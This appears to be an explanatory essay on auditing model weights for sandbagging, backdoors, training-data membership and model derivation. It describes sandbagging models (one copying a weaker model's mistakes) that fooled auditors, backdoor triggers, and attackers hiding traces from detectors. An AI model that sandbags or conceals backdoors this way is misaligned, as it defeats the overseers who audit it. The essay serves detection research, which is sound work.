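The auditors had the weights of the five models but no training history, and the rules barred them from working out which base models the five came from. They also had a small model they could trust for comparison. In the first phase they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers for activations. The probes had learned to distinguish a model told to be honest from the same model told to be dishonest.

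The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, one of the two dishonest models, was fit to deploy. They could not detect Cedar's dishonesty from its transcripts because its mistakes were copied from a weaker model's genuine mistakes.

The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many different tests, and no other model scored so consistently high. But double negatives also set off the probes, and the auditors could not establish what the probes were responding to, so they gave the scores little weight. The probes did not work at all on Oak. So the activations held evidence about one sandbagger, Cedar, that the transcripts lacked, but the auditors still lost, for much the same reasons as the agent in AuditBench.

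In the second phase, the rules allowed training. The auditors fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test problem, on the theory that a single example cannot teach a new skill but may bring out one the model already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. They still classified only two models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. It also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging.

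Fine-tuning of this kind is another way to use the weights. The auditor changes them and then looks at the model's answers, without having to interpret its internals. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, which works in a similar way, produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8% from AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. A single response claiming sandbagging therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

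### Is the loss enough for membership inference?

For membership inference, the dispute over internals is partly mathematical. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible attack needs only the model's loss on the text in question, provided that training behaves in a certain way. Their assumption is

P(weights | training data) ∝ exp(−total loss on the training data / T),

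where ∝ means "is proportional to" and T measures how random the training process is. Under this assumption, weights with a low total loss are more likely to result from training, and any two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

To see what follows, take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain text. The auditor wants to know how much more probable the model's weights are if training used the dataset with the text. All the other documents contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so they cancel, leaving

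likelihood ratio = exp((τ − loss) / T).

Here τ is roughly the text's typical loss in models that have not trained on it. With invented numbers, if τ is 3, the suspect model's loss is 2 and T is 0.5, then the ratio is e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. The ratio depends on the weights only through the loss they give this text, so a white-box attack has no advantage. The auditor still needs τ, and contamination is hard to prove because that same comparison is missing.

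Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption that the probability of training reaching certain weights depends only on their loss. That assumption suits a special kind of training in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the software adds carefully designed noise. Ordinary training takes a limited number of steps of noticeable size. They show that the probability then also depends on the gradients and on the Hessian, a table that describes how the loss curves around those weights, so two sets of weights with the same loss need not be equally likely.

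A simple case shows how gradients can contain extra evidence. Suppose training has settled at a point where the gradients of all the training texts add up to zero. For any given text, the gradients of the other training texts then add up to the exact opposite of its own gradient if it was in the training set, and to zero if it was not. An auditor who can calculate the gradients could tell these cases apart even if the text's loss were the same in both.

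Suri and colleagues turned this idea into an attack and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box method that uses many comparison models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Data | Attack using the weights | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.542 | 0.568 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.594 | 0.578 |

On the shopping records, at a 1% false positive rate, their attack caught 13.7% of the training items and LiRA caught 4.7%. Their attack also uses every other item in the training set, which could have explained its lead. To test this, they gave a black-box attack the same information on a smaller set of shopping records. It scored 0.737 and theirs scored 0.791, so at least some of the advantage seems to come from the weights.

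This refutes the general claim that the loss is always enough. But the attack requires all the other training data, the learning rate and other training settings, and Suri and colleagues report that it performs much worse without the other data. Reading the weights has therefore been shown to help only someone who already knows almost the entire training history.

The calculations are also slow and need a lot of memory. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries for a model with 8 billion weights. An approximate method avoids storing it, but took 85 seconds per item on a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, while computing the loss took 0.004 seconds. The derivation assumes that training has settled near a minimum, which may not be true of a large language model that sees most of its data only once.

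Nobody knows how large the gap is between the best white-box attack and the best black-box attack. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still treats black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, and no practical result for language models contradicts that.

### Where looking inside has helped

Internals have been most useful when the auditor cannot guess what to ask, or when the model's answers are misleading. Khilar recovered trigger words from a weight difference, and no prompt list of realistic size would have included "Quartz ledger:". On Cedar, the model's answers were misleading and the probes' scores were right, though the auditors could not tell at the time that they were. The natural language autoencoder helped to find a hidden objective when the training data were missing, which is the situation the argument for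 traces describes.

For broad habits such as flattery or political bias, free questioning has worked at least as well as examining the model's internals. Neither improved much on plain chat when a model had learned its behaviour from conversations and then gone through the stricter secrecy training. For contamination, the practical evidence still comes from word-for-word completions and token probabilities. An auditor with limited time would do well to start with batches of raw text completions and prefilled replies, which are quick to produce, and use the internals to find further questions to ask. A suspicion based on an activation is much more convincing once someone can get the model to show the behaviour.

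## How much must be known about training before a trace can be read?

A number taken from a model's weights can't be interpreted by itself. Khilar's raw score for "ledger", for example, was uninformative until he compared it with scores from clean fine-tunes. Everyone who reads traces needs models with known histories for comparison, and this dependence leads to the most serious objection to the argument for traces.

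The argument offers traces as a substitute for laws about training, because an auditor without the training history can't apply those laws. But the strength of a trace as evidence of poisoning depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(trace | poisoned training) / P(trace | clean training).

Both probabilities depend on what training does, so the auditor needs laws about training. These come from calibration, which means measuring models with known histories to learn what readings to expect.

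### A similarity of 0.99

A dispute in South Korea shows how people can misread a trace they have not calibrated. On 30 December 2025, Upstage released Solar Open 100B under a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

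Ko's evidence came from the normalisation weights, short lists of numbers that help keep each layer's activations in a workable range. He compared the two models' lists by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the match reached 96.8% in some layers, while Dong-Ilbo's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026) gives 98.9%. Ko expected only about 0.38 from independent models, so he took the match as proof.

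The 0.38 was the mistake. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so almost any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have opposite patterns, yet their cosine similarity is 0.987. Their Pearson correlation, which is computed after subtracting each list's average, is −1. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, recommended using Pearson correlation for normalisation weights.

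Sionic AI then repeated the analysis with two reference models. One was Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently, and the other was INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. The results in Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* were approximately as follows:

| Pair of models | Relation | Highest cosine similarity in any layer | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
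| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A similarity of 0.99 was normal for unrelated models, so it was hardly evidence of copying. Solar's layers also resembled the wrong GLM layers almost as much as the matching ones, with average similarities of 0.94 and 0.95. Sionic AI withdrew its earlier technical conclusion but said that normalisation weights alone could not settle the question. This caution is reasonable because these weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, according to Upstage, and the only derived pair included a fine-tune that had left most of them unchanged in the deeper layers. Heavier retraining might have lowered the correlation.

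On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, responded by presenting the model's training logs and saved intermediate versions to about 70 industry and government officials, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The model's error began high and fell during training, as expected for a model that starts from random weights. A copy of GLM would probably have started with a low error. Asia Business Daily reported the matter as settled. The training records were more direct evidence, but most auditors could not have obtained them.

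### General laws and one model's history

A defender of traces can reply that calibration relies on general laws, not on the suspect model's own history. Sionic AI used Phi to learn what unrelated models look like, without any information about how Upstage had trained Solar. Similarly, a doctor can recognise a fever by knowing the normal temperature of healthy people, without knowing how the patient fell ill.

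*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence for this reply because it is known how its test behaves on independently trained models. The result is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a value below 0.01 should occur about once in 100 comparisons. For related models, the result was almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch. They also traced each layer of two smaller models to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make it.

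The objection is right that nobody can interpret a trace without some law about training. A missing training history does not make all such laws useless. But the laws used in calibration link training to something inside the model rather than directly to behaviour, so they are not laws of training history as defined here. The argument can therefore survive the objection if we drop the suggestion that traces make knowledge of training unnecessary.

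The reply shows that the auditor doesn't need the suspect model's complete training history, but the auditor may still need some of it to choose suitable reference models. A harmless difference between the suspect's training and that of the reference models can look like a sign of poisoning.

In a test with six triggers, Khilar recovered a piece of every trigger, whether he had trained the clean reference models on the same task as the suspect model or on an unrelated one. But the learning rate could cause false alarms. He had set the alarm threshold at the highest score from a separate group of clean models. Two of six further clean models exceeded it by about 5%, and he had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

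An auditor usually can't find the learning rate in a model's files. Khilar corrected for this by rescaling the changes in each model's weights to a typical size before comparing them. The method then flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that run. An auditor can therefore sometimes correct for an unknown part of the history, but only after a researcher has discovered that it matters. Khilar discovered that the learning rate matters by deliberately training models at different rates, but nobody can test every difference that might affect a reading.

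### The cost of reference models

The amount of calibration an auditor needs depends on what they want to learn. Khilar's method needs six clean fine-tunes of the base model and some preparatory calculations, which take less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. It needs no poisoned models, so it can show that a word's score is unusual for a clean model but not how often poisoned models produce such a score. It therefore helps estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio but not the numerator.

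Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues estimated both halves, using 1,500 adapters to calibrate three model families and another 300 to test the results. Adapters take little compute to train, but an auditor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not train hundreds of models like it from scratch, and so has no close reference population.

### What an alarm is worth

Researchers also need clean models to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Microsoft's team, whose scanner detected 87.8% of the fixed-phrase backdoors, tried it on only 13 clean models, with no alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no alarms in 13 independent tests is

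(1 − f)<sup>13</sup>.

This chance falls to 5% when f is 20.6%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above 20.6%.

Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 models, of which 2%, or 20, have a backdoor of the kind in the experiment. The scanner should flag about 17.6 of those 20. If it has a false-alarm rate of 1%, it should also flag 9.8 of the 980 clean models, and the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is

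17.6 / (17.6 + 9.8) = 64%.

With a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, the scanner flags about 202 clean models, and the chance falls to 8%. The next table shows how many clean models researchers would have to test, without a single alarm, to rule out higher false-alarm rates with 95% confidence:

| Clean models tested, with no alarms | Highest false-alarm rate not ruled out | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored, at that rate |
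|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 8% |
| 59 | 5% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 64% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |

The 8% is pessimistic. If all false-alarm rates seemed equally likely before the test, then after 13 clean models raise no alarms, the expected rate is 1/15, or 6.7%, and a flagged model has a 21% chance of being backdoored. Errors in the detection rate matter much less. If the scanner detected only 75% of backdoors, the 64% would fall to 60%.

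The 2% is an assumption, since nobody knows how many released models have backdoors. If the share is one in 1,000, then even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flagged model has only an 8% chance of being backdoored.

Each alarm from the scanner comes with a candidate trigger, which the auditor can try on new prompts. This should expose many false alarms, but it isn't possible when an alarm is based only on weight statistics. The detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters in each family, which doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8% for a single family. At that rate, if 2% of adapters were poisoned and the detector caught all of them, a flagged adapter would have only a 26% chance of being poisoned.

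### From small models to large ones

A detector calibrated on small models may not work on large ones, although calibrating it that way would be much cheaper. In Lelle's results, the weight statistic that worked perfectly on his Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights did only somewhat better than guessing on the one with 7 billion.

The larger model learned the backdoor more easily, even though the statistic was worse at detecting it there. After training on five poisoned examples, the 7-billion-weight model responded to the trigger 58% of the time, while the smaller one never did. The larger model needed about 15 examples for the full effect and the smaller one about 25. The weight changes were also concentrated in a different type of matrix in the larger model than in the smaller one.

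Laws about behaviour did not always transfer between models either. Lelle's trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cites one of the RFCs, a series of internet standards documents. The smaller Qwen model also responded to other RFC references 96% of the time on average, but to similar references to other standards only 17% of the time. A Llama model with 1 billion weights had instead learned to respond to "per". Phrases that began with this word triggered the backdoor 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other phrases. An auditor who had studied only the Qwen model might try many RFC numbers on the Llama model without putting "per" first, and miss the backdoor.

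Lelle's behavioural detector transferred better, probably because how often a phrase changes a model's answers can be compared directly between models. The size of a weight change is harder to compare. In Khilar's clean fine-tunes of SmolLM2, changes at each place he measured were 0.96 to 1.05 times the typical size. For a small Qwen model, they were 0.60 to 1.27 times. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored at least 2.2 times the alarm threshold, but the lowest-scoring backdoored Qwen model reached only 1.34 times its threshold. Khilar had set the Qwen threshold using a single clean model.

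On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar's uncalibrated score ranked a word from the trigger between 370th and 666th. Calibration improved poor rankings in smaller models and might do the same here, but he has not tried it at that size. Transfer between kinds of task is also limited. Reese and colleagues report that techniques developed for image recognition often fail on language, and that the TrojAI teams had to do significant work each time they moved to a new area.

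### Laboratory backdoors and real ones

Researchers made all the poisoned models in these reference populations, and they usually use a lot of poison because they want a backdoor that works reliably and takes little compute to train. If real attackers use less poison or mix it with more varied data, their models may have much weaker traces.

Minder and colleagues found much weaker traces in their model organisms after training on mixed data, and they recommend choosing training examples that do not all share one theme. Detectors would then probably perform worse in published tests, but the results would be a better guide to how the detectors perform on released models.

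Weaker traces would also make an alarm less reliable. If the scanner detected only 30% of backdoors, with a 1% false-alarm rate and 2% of models backdoored, the chance that a flagged model is backdoored would fall from 64% to 38%.

Clean reference models can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop these without any attack, because they learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Someone who discovers such a "natural trojan" may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. A detector that flags the model has found a real problem in its present behaviour, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that someone poisoned the training data. Researchers who count the detection as a false alarm will underestimate how useful the detector is to a company deciding whether to deploy the model.

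An attacker who expects an inspection can also hide the traces that detectors rely on, so a detection rate measured on past attacks doesn't apply to an attacker who has studied the detector. Theoretical results show that some backdoors cannot be found from a model's parameters.

### When the reader already has a guess

An auditor might try to avoid building a reference population by giving the weights to a capable language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about how people train neural networks. In November 2026, a report described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identifying from a small network's weights which game the network had learned to play. However, a language model may give the right answer because it would have guessed that answer without the weights.

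Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained image-recognition networks with about 125,000 weights each and gave all the weights as text to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the networks. When asked which dataset a network had trained on, it correctly named CIFAR-10, a very common collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence.

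Claude also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It gave the same answer, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed shuffled the weights within each part of a CIFAR-10 network, which left that network no better than guessing. Claude's answer of "CIFAR-10" was therefore almost no evidence that a network had trained on CIFAR-10 rather than on fast food. Its answers did depend partly on the weights, since it recognised that networks trained on Japanese characters had seen simple strokes, although it called the characters digits.

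A further test distinguished what Claude read in the weights from what it remembered about CIFAR-10. The dataset has a standard order for its ten categories, and Ahmed moved the vehicles to different positions in the network's output. Claude correctly grouped the outputs in those positions but named them according to the standard order, so it described automobiles, ships and trucks as four-legged animals. It interpreted nine pairs of categories and got all of them wrong.

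Some of Claude's readings were accurate because it knew general facts about training. It worked out that one network had stopped after about three training steps. PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, keeps running averages that start at 1 and by default retain 90% of their previous value at each step. After three steps, the part left over from the starting value is

0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.729,

and Claude found averages close to this. It had read part of a network's history from a trace by using a general law, without any record of that network's training. If Ahmed had changed the default setting, the same reasoning would have given the wrong number of steps.

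Claude also inferred that the networks trained on Japanese characters had seen only grey images, because their weights for red, green and blue never differed by more than 0.385. The conclusion was correct, but in two networks trained on colour photographs of food, these weights differed by at most 0.383 and 0.382. Claude made the same kind of mistake as Ko, who relied on a similarity of 0.99 without checking how often unrelated models reach it.

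Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, on one language model, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too hard for any reader. A language model with tools might do better. An auditor who uses one can easily repeat Ahmed's controls by also giving it a shuffled version of the suspect model's weights and the weights of a few networks whose training data is known but obscure.
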